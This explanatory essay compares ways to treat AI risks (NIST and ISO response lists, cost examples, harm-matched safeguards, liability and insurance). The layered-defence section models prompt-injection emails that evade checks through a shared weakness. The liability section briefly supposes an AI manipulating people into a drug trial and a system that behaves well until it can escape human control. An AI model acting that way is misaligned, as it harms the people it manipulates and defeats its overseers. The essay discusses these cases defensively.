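# Responses to AI risks: mitigation, transfer, avoidance and acceptance, and which technical measures match which harms

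## The four responses to a risk and how a choice among them is made

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong in an activity, judging how likely and how bad it would be, and deciding what to do about it. The last step is called risk treatment. Insurers, engineers and banks settled most of the vocabulary long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). The usual choices are to reduce the risk, move its cost to someone else, avoid the activity that causes it, or accept it. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays faces these choices, as do the company that sells the software and, in its own way, the regulator that lets both of them go ahead.

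People who agree on the four responses disagree about which should come first. They disagree partly about facts, such as how well a given safeguard works or whether anyone can quantify the risk of a rare disaster. Some of the disagreement is only about words, because the standards use different terms for the same thing and occasionally give one term several meanings.

### Risk, harm and the four responses

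A harm is damage to someone or something, such as lost money, an injury, an unfair job rejection or the exposure of a private conversation. The *Executive Summary* (2023) of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists individuals, groups, organisations, communities, society, the environment and the planet as possible victims. Likelihood is the chance that a harm happens within a stated period or number of uses. Severity is how large the harm is if it happens.

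NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the framework, defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. This definition doesn't specify how to combine the two. The most common way is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $10 a year. Multiplying is convenient, but it discards information, which causes some of the difficulty in choosing a response.

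Mitigation means making a harm less likely or less severe. For example, an online shop might require an employee to approve every refund above $200 that its chatbot proposes. Transfer means moving the cost of a harm to another party by contract, liability law or insurance. A dental clinic that uses AI software to record and write up appointments might require the vendor to pay for any losses from leaked recordings, though this wouldn't prevent a leak. Avoidance means stopping the activity that creates the risk, or never starting it. A school worried about false accusations might stop using software that guesses whether a chatbot wrote a pupil's essay.

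Acceptance is a decision, by someone entitled to make it, to bear a risk without further treatment. For example, a café owner accepts a risk if she prints a menu translated by a free app, knowing that a dish or two may be comically mistranslated. If she had never considered that possibility, she would have faced the same risk without accepting it.

Some risk usually remains after an organisation has applied its measures. This is called residual risk. To find it, according to ProtectUK, a British police site with security guidance for businesses, the assessor estimates likelihood and impact again, taking into account both existing and new controls. The new estimates show whether the controls do enough and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Judging whether it is acceptable requires a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation or society has said it will bear.

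Mitigation includes far more kinds of action than the other three responses, and for AI these include several technical measures that people often recommend by name. Data cleaning corrects, removes, relabels or reweights training data before a model learns from it, usually in the hope of making decisions fairer. Encryption scrambles the messages that AI agents (systems that use a model to plan and take actions with software tools) send one another, so that outsiders cannot read them. Retrieval finds relevant documents for a model to use in its answers, in the hope that it will make fewer false statements.

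### Where the list of four comes from

The list of four risk responses is widely used for AI largely because of NIST, which released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023 after public drafts, comments and workshops. The framework's practical part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting and possible impacts, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response. Each function has numbered outcomes that an organisation should be able to show it has achieved.

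In outcome Manage 1.3, NIST asks organisations to develop, plan and document responses to the risks they consider high priority, which "can include mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting". The words "can include" leave the list open, though summaries tend to present it as closed. Because the outcome concerns high-priority risks, NIST evidently regards acceptance as a possible response to serious risks as well as trivial ones. NIST also notes in the playbook that all four responses, including acceptance, require planning and resources.

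In Manage 1.4, NIST asks organisations to document the residual risks to downstream acquirers and end users. It defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. According to the playbook, this includes risks that an organisation has accepted or transferred, because they may still affect the people who buy or use the system. A company that has insured itself against a lawsuit should therefore keep the underlying harm on its list of residual risks. NIST also suggests telling downstream users about that harm, along with the system's known limitations and the requirements for using it safely.

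After the mapping stage, NIST expects an organisation to know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision on designing, developing or deploying the system. Avoidance thus comes up first, before anyone has measured much. It comes up again later, when the organisation decides whether development or deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1), considers workable alternatives that use no AI (Manage 2.1) and sets up a means of switching off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its purpose (Manage 2.4).

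NIST is revising the framework, according to the project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, and will update the playbook once the framework is done. The revision is partly a response to the White House, which in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction applies directly to some outcomes, such as the one on workforce diversity, but Manage 1.3 and 1.4 mention none of these subjects. Meanwhile, NIST has kept adding to the framework, most recently with an April 2026 concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

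US agencies have begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, explains in a footnote (OCC, 2026) that the new term covers the same technologies, along with their promise and potential, and cites an executive order published in October 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, has the new title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

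### The longer list in ISO 31000

Outside the United States, and in most large companies anywhere, the more familiar list comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 31000 is its general guideline on managing risk, and ISO Guide 73 is the accompanying vocabulary. BCMpedia, an online reference on business continuity, reproduces the ISO definition in its entry *Risk Treatment*. The definition lists seven options, compared with NIST's four. e-Governance Academy's *Risk Treatment and Security Controls* describes a third list, from the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27005:2018, which also has four options but names them differently from NIST.

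| NIST | ISO Guide 73 and ISO 31000 | ISO/IEC 27005:2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | Remove the source of the risk; change the likelihood; change the consequences | Modification |
| Transfer | Share the risk with another party, including by contract or risk financing | Sharing |
| Avoid | Decide not to start or continue the activity | Avoidance |
| Accept | Retain the risk by informed decision | Retention |
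| (none) | Take or increase risk to pursue an opportunity | (none) |

Most of the extra length comes from a useful split of mitigation into three. Requiring a second check before a chatbot pays a refund changes the likelihood of a wrong payment. Capping refunds at $50 changes the consequences. Taking away the chatbot's power to pay refunds removes the source. Removing the source is close to avoidance, and the engineering site Accendo Reliability describes it as a way of avoiding the risk altogether. The simplest way to tell mitigation from avoidance is to ask whether the activity continues. The shop has mitigated the risk if the chatbot still answers customers but no longer handles money, and has avoided it if the chatbot is switched off.

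Taking more risk to pursue an opportunity is an option in ISO 31000 but not in NIST's list. ISO 31000 includes it because it uses "risk" to cover good surprises as well as bad ones. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2025) likewise counts increasing a risk as a legitimate strategy for an organisation that wants a larger reward. This fairly describes what a company does when it decides how much autonomy to give an AI agent, whether or not anyone writes it down. But including this option also leads to confusion over terms. Engineers Australia's summary of the ISO list calls it "accepting or increasing the risk" and lists "retaining the risk" separately, while a reader coming from NIST would take accepting and retaining to be the same thing.

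"Mitigation" is just as ambiguous. According to a note to the ISO definition, people sometimes use it for any treatment of a risk with bad consequences, including insurance. In this broad sense, "we have mitigated the risk" may mean only that somebody else will pay. Here, "mitigation" always means making the harm itself less likely or less severe.

ISO's general list applies to AI through ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023 and adopted as a European standard the following year. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice on AI except where none was thought necessary, as with several of the basic principles. It adopts the definitions in ISO Guide 73, so the seven options carry over. It also warns that international standards define "risk" in significantly different ways, some counting only bad outcomes, and that this often causes confusion.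 A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the policies, roles and reviews that make up an organisation's management system for controlling its AI risks. According to ISO, a third edition of ISO 31000 has reached the committee draft stage, and the comment period has closed.

The lists differ mainly in how finely they divide the options, and none includes a rule for choosing among them. According to Accendo Reliability's summary, ISO advises weighing the benefit of each option against its cost, effort and disadvantages, and combining options where that works better. This advice is sensible but not very specific, and people have looked for a firmer rule.

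### A ladder from the level of risk to the response

*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Huawei's research centre in Singapore, proposes choosing the response directly from the level of risk. The analyst starts with a table in which each row is something an agent might do and each column is an indicator, such as privacy, confidentiality of data, or whether someone can audit the action afterwards. The analyst ticks the cells where the action satisfies the indicator and gives each row an overall risk level, and each level has its own response.

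Mo and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes and answers phone calls for its owner. At level 0, the lowest, the owner accepts the risk and lets the agent call on its own. At level 1 the owner reduces the risk by having the system analyse past calls to find safer options. At level 2 the owner should transfer the risk by choosing an AI service with sufficient insurance, and at level 3 the owner should avoid it by giving up the plan to call. They also offer a mathematical method, in which a simulation or a probability model replaces the ticks, but the level of risk still determines which of the four responses to use.

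A product team can apply the ladder in an afternoon, two teams that agree on the ticks will reach the same answer, and nobody can quietly accept a risk that the table puts at the top. But the ladder is untested. The phone agent is hypothetical, and the paper reports no trial with users or working systems. It describes the framework as newly proposed and in need of more work before it can be launched.

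The example also shows weaknesses in the idea. Suppose the risk at level 2 is that the agent will read out confidential information to the wrong person. Insurance may compensate the owner, but that person will still have heard the information. It would be much better for the agent to read back the name and number and wait for a yes before dialling. That is mitigation, which the ladder reserves for level 1. The measure prescribed at level 1 also raises a privacy concern of its own, because it requires a system to go through the owner's call history. The ISO definition allows for treatments that create new risks in this way.

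OCC's guidance to examiners instead uses the level of risk to guide how much mitigation is needed, so a bank's controls can become stronger as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Higher stakes may warrant tighter limits on what the agent does alone, more direct human oversight, more independent checking and better recovery plans. OCC's example is that a simple rule-following program with the power to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. On the ladder of Mo and colleagues, by contrast, a higher level calls for a switch from mitigation to insurance and then to giving up. OCC's approach seems more defensible, because the gravity of a harm is a reason to work harder at preventing it rather than to replace prevention with insurance.

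### Frequency against severity

The other well-known rule is older and comes from insurance. Textbooks on insurance and corporate risk have long taught it as a grid that treats likelihood (which they usually call frequency) and severity separately.

| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | Accept | Transfer |
| High frequency | Mitigate | Avoid |

The reasoning behind each cell is economic. A company accepts small, rare losses because they cost less than the paperwork of doing anything about them. Small, frequent losses add up, but they are predictable, so insuring them makes little sense because the insurer would charge the company for its own losses plus expenses and a profit. A preventive measure can soon pay for itself because it acts on every one of those events. Insurance suits large, rare losses. A single company may never have one or may be bankrupted by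 one, while an insurer with thousands of customers can expect a fairly steady number each year. Pooling doesn't help when losses are both large and frequent, and no insurer will cover them at a price worth paying. The company must stop the activity or find a measure strong enough to move the risk into another cell.

Under both the grid and the ladder, the owner accepts risks that are rare and trivial and avoids those that are frequent and disastrous. The two methods differ on the risks in between, where most real decisions lie. A ladder has only one dimension, so a thousand small losses and one enormous loss can get the same level and so the same response, while the grid assigns them different responses. If an analyst sets the level by the worst thing that could happen, a rare catastrophe goes to the top of the ladder and the owner gives up the activity. Under the grid, the owner would continue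 the activity and insure against the catastrophe.

The grid has three weaknesses. Severity depends on an organization's finances, so the same harm belongs in different cells for a start-up and a large bank. Placing a risk on the grid also requires an estimate of its frequency, which is hard to make for a system that has existed for six months. Finally, the grid leaves out what the available measures cost and how well they work. If a $50 fix removes nine-tenths of a rare but severe risk, the fix should come before insurance, whichever cell the risk is in.

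Both rules share that last weakness, which is why the level of risk cannot settle the choice, however carefully it is measured. Mitigation depends on whether a measure exists that works against this particular harm. Transfer depends on whether another party will take on the cost, and for how much. Avoidance depends on what the activity is worth and what would replace it, since turning off a mediocre AI system may mean going back to a worse manual process. Acceptance depends on who is deciding and with what authority. Manage 1.2 in NIST's framework covers some of this by having organisations rank risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and the available resources or methods. The level of risk is much more useful for deciding which risks to look at first than for choosing a response.

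### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI assistant answers 1,000,000 customer questions a year and gets 2% of them, or 20,000, wrong. One in a hundred of those wrong answers costs the company $400 in refunds and staff time, so it has 200 costly errors and an expected loss of $80,000 a year.

Putting the loss in dollars lets the company compare it with everything else it could spend money on. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin on new draft guidance, similarly urges organisations to express technology risks in general in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can allocate resources among them.

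Suppose now that retrieval would cost $25,000 a year and halve the errors.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers a year | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors that cost the company money | 200 | 100 |
| Expected loss | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of retrieval | $0 | $25,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $65,000 |

Retrieval saves $40,000 and costs $25,000, so the company comes out $15,000 ahead. The remaining $40,000 is residual risk, which the company may well accept as a cost of doing business. Retrieval prevents 100 costly errors a year, so it saves money only if each error would cost the company more than $250. If each cost $200, a company that considered only its own finances would skip retrieval, even though the assistant would mislead just as many people as when errors cost more.

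The company also faces a different sort of risk, a 0.5% chance each year of losing a lawsuit over something the assistant has done, at a cost of $10 million. The expected cost is 0.005 × $10,000,000, or $50,000 a year. By that measure, the lawsuit is only slightly worse than the $40,000 of everyday errors left after retrieval, and a ladder based on expected loss would probably put both on the same rung.

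The two risks differ in how much their cost varies from year to year. If the errors occur independently of one another, the number of costly ones will stay fairly close to 100, and in most years they will cost between about $32,000 and $48,000. The lawsuit averages $50,000 a year, but it costs nothing in 199 years out of 200 and $10 million in the other. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such judgment is about 4.9%, so a company with $3 million in reserve has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of bankruptcy within a decade. It may reasonably pay an insurer $70,000 a year to take the risk, even though it will lose $20,000 a year on average by doing so. A company with $5 billion in reserve could just as reasonably keep the risk and save the $20,000.

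Deciding whether to avoid the risk also requires knowing how much the assistant is worth. If it saves the company $400,000 a year in staff time, switching it off to avoid the lawsuit would cost eight times the expected loss. The company should never have built it if it saves only $30,000, which is less than the expected loss.

Retrieval might also make a lawsuit over a wrong answer less likely, but it would do nothing to prevent one over a leak of customer data. A single expected-loss figure for the assistant doesn't show this difference, and the company can see it only by asking which measure affects which harm.

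The calculation so far counts only the company's own money. Of the 20,000 wrong answers in the first year, 19,800 cost the company nothing. Many of those will have been harmless, but others will have led customers to miss a deadline for returning goods or buy the wrong part, and those customers either never traced the loss to the assistant or never claimed for it. If the 19,800 answers cost customers an average of $5 each, customers lose $99,000 in total, which is more than the company's entire loss.

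Leaving out customers' losses can change the decision. If retrieval cost $60,000 a year, the company would turn it down because it would save the company only $40,000. But it would also save customers $49,500, so the combined savings would exceed the cost. The company could instead cut its expected loss by the same $40,000 by rewriting its terms of service so that only half as many claims succeed. That would cost only a lawyer's fee for a few hours' work, but the assistant would still give 20,000 wrong answers a year.

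## The case for reducing AI risks with measures matched to each harm

A company can cut its own losses, as in the worked example, without preventing any wrong answers. Transfer and acceptance leave the harm in place, while avoidance gives up the system's benefits. Mitigation is the only one of the four responses that can reduce the harm and keep the system running, which is the main reason to try it first.

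### The argument for mitigation

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) presents AI risk management as a way to minimise harms such as threats to civil liberties "while also providing opportunities to maximize positive impacts". NIST adds that AI systems with proper controls can reduce unfair outcomes. This counts against avoidance, because an employer that rejects a hiring tool for fear of bias still has to choose among applicants, and its managers may be more biased than the tool.

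Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue that the benefits of AI depend on managing its risks, because misuse and malfunctions erode trust and slow adoption. Their *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped produce, describes 17 kinds of technical safeguard, from removing harmful training data to confining an agent where it cannot affect the outside world. The report makes no policy recommendations.

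All this assumes that someone knows what causes the harm, which is often true. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists known root causes of AI failures, much as European safety law lists the hazards of machinery. One is overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Developers can detect it by comparing the model's scores on training examples and new ones, and they have standard techniques for reducing it. Discrimination is harder to treat because people must first agree on what counts as fair.

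*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would require developers of the most capable models to write down, before training a model, how much protection it needs at each level of capability, with protection increasing as the model becomes more capable. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skill must have a particular level of security to keep the yearly risk of major economic damage, set at $500 million, below 1%.

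The argument is weaker for unfamiliar risks. Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that researchers still understand little of how models work inside. A cause that nobody has identified is much harder to act on than a known one, such as biased hiring records or an agent with too many passwords.

### Four questions to ask about a measure

Even a familiar harm usually has several possible causes. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose software detects light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. The training images may include too few dark-skinned people. The fault may also lie in the loss function, which scores the model's errors during training, or in the metric engineers use to judge the finished model, since a model can average 98% accuracy and still perform badly for one group.

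Schnitzer and colleagues classify each cause by when, how and where to treat it. For someone choosing a measure, this comes down to four questions:

1. What is the harm?
2. What causes it?
3. Where in the system does the measure act?
4. Which causes does it leave untouched?

Adding photographs of dark-skinned pedestrians changes the car's training data. If the engineers keep judging the model by its average accuracy, they may never find out whether the photographs helped. They can easily forget the causes that a measure leaves untouched, because the measure can work as designed while the harm continues.

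The following table applies the questions to eight harms, with one common cause and one kind of measure for each.

| Harm | A common cause | A measure | Where it acts | Causes it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Training data that record past bias | Data cleaning | Data, before training | A biased objective; managers who apply the results unevenly |
| Interception of messages | Outsiders can read network traffic | Encryption | Connection between sender and receiver | A hijacked or deceived agent at either end |
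| False information | The model lacks the relevant facts | Retrieval | Input to the model | Wrong documents; a model that misreads correct ones |
| Privacy leaks | An agent can fetch records that its user may not see | Giving the agent only its user's access rights | Databases and tools | Personal data that the model memorised in training |
| Malicious instructions hidden in content | The model treats text that it reads as a command | Filters on incoming content | Between the content and the model | Wordings that the filter does not recognise |
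| Dangerous misuse | The model supplies harmful knowledge on request | Filters on requests and answers | Before and after the model runs | Harmful projects split into innocent-looking requests |
| Excessive agent permissions | Developers gave the agent more tools than it needs | Fewer tools; human approval of risky actions | Between the agent and its tools | Mistakes with the remaining tools |
| Over-reliance by users | Right and wrong answers look equally confident | Visible sources and warnings | User interface | Time pressure; trust built up by earlier correct answers |

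Writing out the causes makes some mismatches between measures and harms obvious. Encryption and content filters are both security measures, but encryption does nothing about a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's email, because the email arrives intact with the instruction still in it.

One harm can also weaken the measure used against another. Requiring human approval limits what an agent can do, but Bengio and colleagues warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without checking it enough, weakens human oversight. For example, an employee who has approved 200 harmless actions may approve the next one without reading it.

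Where a measure acts can matter a great deal. To keep a model from helping with biological weapons, a developer can remove some virology papers from its training data or filter its answers later. Bengio and colleagues consider both approaches effective, within limits. Filtering a huge dataset is expensive and error-prone, while content filters need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. The choice matters most when people can download the model, because they can then run it without the filter but can't as easily restore knowledge it never learned.

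Few specialists know the measures for all eight harms. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers and identified 79 types of mitigation in AI ethics research and 70 in AI safety research, with some overlap. Fairness is mainly a subject for ethics researchers, and robustness against attack for safety researchers. Only 59 of the papers seriously brought the two fields' concerns together, and none of those dealt with robustness against attack.

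A single technique can serve as more than one response to risk. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant searches the hospital's documents before it answers, and finds no source for 150 of 1,000 questions. If it answered those 150 anyway and got 40% wrong, it would give 60 false answers. Declining to answer prevents all 60 but also withholds 90 correct answers. This mitigates the risk of the assistant as a whole, which keeps running, and avoids the risk of answering the 150 questions. Declining is probably the better choice for questions about drug doses but not for questions about visiting hours.

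### Long lists of measures

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures for reducing AI risks from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. Their evidence scan, part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, covered widely discussed documents from governments, standards bodies and research organisations. They didn't search systematically, and they left out industry-specific measures. They tried using language models for the extraction but did it themselves because the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures.

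They sorted all but 16 of the measures into four categories, with 23 subcategories.

| Category | Measures | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38) |

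Only about one measure in eight is technical. Testing and auditing is the largest subcategory overall, but testing reduces harm only when someone acts on the results.

The lists are less helpful for matching measures to harms. Saeri and colleagues found that seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their measures to risks, two do so only implicitly and four don't. Those four include the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and the framework by Campos and colleagues, so even prominent advocates of mitigation leave much of the matching to readers. Just over a third of the 831 measures come from documents without explicit links. Saeri and colleagues tried grouping the measures by risk, but found that more of them fitted a scheme based partly on the stages of a system's life. They call mapping measures to risks a critical next step.

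They did not assess how well the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another, and they did not record whether the 13 documents do. The counts therefore show what people recommend, which may be quite different from what works. Bengio and colleagues give the known limits of each technical safeguard they describe, but find little evidence about how well risk management works in practice.

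### What developers and firms do

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) studied how developers choose measures in practice by interviewing 35 people at IBM who build AI agents. In interviews of about an hour, each developer drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The developer then added the controls the team used against each. Lee and colleagues grouped these controls into five strategies.

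| Strategy | Examples, with the number of developers who described them |
|---|---|
| Constrain the agent | Fixed actions or outputs (15); restricted tools (8); human approval (7); easier goals (5) |
| Reduce and recover from errors | Checks on the agent's work (14); retries and self-correction (5); time limits (3) |
| Secure data and tools | Filtering data that enters or leaves (11); access control (9) |
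| Prevent misunderstandings with users | Visible sources and records of actions (13); help with phrasing requests (6) |
| Use established engineering practice | Backups, monitoring and code review (14); better models and data (9) |

Many of these controls fit the causes well. One developer let its agent use a confidential sales database and Google Search, but never together, so that it couldn't pass the data on. Another had its agent ask the user to confirm before deleting anything.

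But the controls often limited the qualities that made the product an agent, such as autonomy and adaptability. "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is," one developer said. One team replaced an agent that chose its own steps with a predefined workflow. Twelve of the 35 developers described a trade-off between mitigation and performance, and 22 said mitigation added to engineering costs.

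This finding weakens the claim that mitigation keeps the benefits of a system, but most of the developers constrained their agents only in part. Asking for confirmation before a deletion barely inconveniences the user. A fixed workflow takes much more away from the user, and a team that adopts one has come close to avoidance, even if the product keeps its name.

The interviews cover only developers at a single company who already had experience dealing with these risks. They record what people said they had done without testing whether it worked, and many of the developers didn't know whether it had. Ten had trouble assessing the risks of their agents, and 13 said that mature controls didn't exist yet. One developer called it "just giving up" when their team settled for a disclaimer.

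Companies generally seem to do less about AI risks than they think they should. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, 74% of respondents called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. For nearly every type of risk, fewer organisations were actively mitigating it than considered it relevant. The difference was especially large for personal privacy and intellectual property infringement. Nearly 60% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI practices.

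The share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same McKinsey survey as IAPP, shows that organisations that had AI incidents became less confident in how they handled them. The share rating their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18% in a year. Only about 8% of organisations reported any incident, so this drop is based on the answers of perhaps 40 organisations.

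A firm that has insured against a risk, or deliberately accepted it, could also say that it isn't mitigating that risk, so the gap between recognising risks and mitigating them doesn't prove neglect. But a lack of training is a poor reason to insure against a risk or accept it.

### Layers of protection and the failures they share

Every measure leaves some causes untouched, so developers often combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare the measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing together protect people from infection in the same way, although none is completely effective on its own.

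Suppose attackers send an AI agent 10,000 emails containing hidden instructions, and three automatic checks each miss 10% of them. If the checks fail independently, 1,000 emails get past the first check, 100 get past the first two and 10 get past all three, a combined miss rate of 0.1%.

Now suppose that 500 of the emails, or 5%, use a trick that defeats every check. Each check still misses 1,000 emails, made up of the 500 with the trick and 500 of the other 9,500. An email without the trick has a (500 ÷ 9,500)³ chance, or about 0.015%, of getting past all three checks, so only one or two will. All 500 emails with the trick will also get through.

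| Number of checks | Emails that get through if checks fail independently | Emails that get through if 5% defeat every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 4 | 1 | 500 |

With three checks, the shared weakness lets through 50 times as many malicious emails as would get through if the checks failed independently. Testing the checks one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would miss 10% with or without the shared weakness. The team has to run the same attacks through all the checks and count how many get past every one. Even then, the 5% may rise, since attackers who discover the weakness will use it in every email.

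Shared weaknesses are a realistic worry for AI systems because developers often use one model to check another. Seventeen of the 35 developers interviewed by Lee and colleagues worried that their controls were inconsistent, and many of those controls relied on language models. One of them said, "You are introducing another point of failure." Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models can be vulnerable to the same inputs, a problem they call monoculture collapse. Agents that are supposed to check one another's errors may also reinforce them. How often this happens will vary by system, and the 5% here is only an illustration.

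A fourth check with the same weakness would stop almost none of the 501 emails. Requiring a person's approval before the agent sends money or files would work better, because it doesn't depend on recognising the trick. Even if the person wrongly approved 30% of the resulting requests, which is a poor record for a reviewer, only about 150 of the emails would succeed, and 70% of the remaining harm would be prevented. A mediocre measure of a different kind can therefore prevent more harm than an excellent one that shares the others' weakness.

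Layered safeguards work best against accidents, malfunctions and deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues expect them to matter less for systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. For example, an AI agent that does its job perfectly may still put people out of work, which a content filter can't prevent.

Some risk also remains however many layers of protection a developer adds, so developers need a rule for when the protection is too weak. Campos and colleagues propose a strict rule: if safeguards fall short of the level a model's capabilities require, the developer must pause development until the safeguards are good enough. They also acknowledge that few mitigations exist for the most consequential risks of frontier AI, which leaves developers to control those risks mainly by limiting what their models can do. A developer that starts with mitigation may therefore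 still have to choose avoidance for the gravest harms.

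## The case for moving the cost through contracts, liability and insurance

A company has little financial reason to pay for safeguards when other people bear the harm, as they did with most of the wrong answers in the worked example. Supporters of transfer want to change that by making companies pay for the harm their systems cause.

Transferring a cost only changes who pays it, so whether the transfer prevents harm depends on what the new payer can do about the cause. Liability law usually moves the cost from the victim to the company that built or ran the system, which can fix it. Insurance then moves the cost to an insurer, which can't fix the system and can only set terms for the company. Insurance therefore weakens the incentive to prevent harm that liability creates, unless the insurer sets its terms well.

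### Why making someone pay might prevent harm

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that current American law is too lenient on AI developers. He points out that victims generally have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts interpret this narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a developer that runs all the standard tests before releasing a model will probably not be liable if someone gets around its safeguards and uses the model for a huge scam, even if the engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

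Weil would instead apply strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its models cause however much care it took. The law already holds people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers to this standard. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, and strict liability would give developers a reason to act on that knowledge, including by delaying a release when the best available safeguards aren't good enough.

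Bankruptcy limits how well liability can deter harm. A company worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, even if it causes $10 trillion of damage. Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses, in which a system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have done much more. His example is an AI system that manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial. The developer would pay for the participants' injuries and for the risk of catastrophe it had created.

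The method depends on how common near misses are. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, the developer must pay a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost for each one. A developer that can pay $10 billion per case would then face the full expected cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe, such as the loss of a million lives valued at $10 million each. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the method only covers catastrophes costing up to $100 billion. Weil acknowledges this limit, which is serious because he also describes a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system would give few warnings.

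In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) defends this approach against three other scholars, who see liability mainly as a stopgap until governments regulate. He concedes that liability suits some problems badly. For instance, nobody can sue over election interference by AI, and the threat of lawsuits won't persuade developers to fund enough of the safety research that benefits everyone.

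Scholars also disagree about how far strict liability should extend. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, supports it for physical injuries, partly because consumers' own health insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products, so they have little reason to avoid those products. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that the usual case for strict liability is biased, and that the cost of insuring against it could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. This objection is strongest for small, common losses, where a customer might prefer a cheaper product to a right to compensation.

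Insurance also pools risk, which is a reason for transfer even if nobody becomes more careful. Suppose 1,000 companies each face the worked example's 0.5% yearly chance of a $10 million judgment, and each pays an insurer $70,000 a year. The insurer collects $70 million and expects to pay for five judgments, or $50 million. With another $50 million of its own capital, it could pay for 12. If the lawsuits are independent, the chance of more than 12 in a year is only about 0.2%. Without insurance, about five companies a year would each owe $10 million, and some would go bankrupt before paying their victims in full.

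But insurance can make a company careless. Suppose requiring a person to approve the assistant's riskier actions costs $10,000 a year and cuts the chance of the lawsuit from 0.5% to 0.2%. The expected loss falls from $50,000 to $20,000, so an uninsured company comes out $20,000 ahead. A fully insured company with a fixed premium would lose the $10,000. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the harm. The insurer can correct it by taking $30,000 off the premium of every company that requires approval, as long as it knows that approval works and can check that companies use it.

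*Insuring AI* (Lior, 2022) treats insurance as a form of regulation. Lior argues that insurers can use the terms of cover to steer companies towards safer behaviour while also helping them adopt AI. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) favours compulsory liability insurance over letting developers choose and pay private safety auditors. An auditor who wants repeat business may be lenient, but an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk.

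### Contracts

Business customers are most likely to encounter risk transfer as an indemnity, a contractual promise to pay another party's losses. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to protect business customers against claims that material from their AI models infringed copyright. If a photographer sued an advertising agency over a generated image, for example, the agency would notify the provider and let it run the defence. The provider would pay the lawyers and any settlement or judgment.

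These promises come with conditions. Microsoft's 2023 version required customers to use its products' built-in content filters and not to try to produce infringing material. OpenAI's business terms excluded customers who switched off its filters, should have known that the output was infringing, or had modified the output. The exclusion for modified output could matter a lot to an advertising agency, which would rarely publish an image without editing it. OpenAI also excluded trademark claims over the commercial use of output, so a generated logo could leave the agency exposed.

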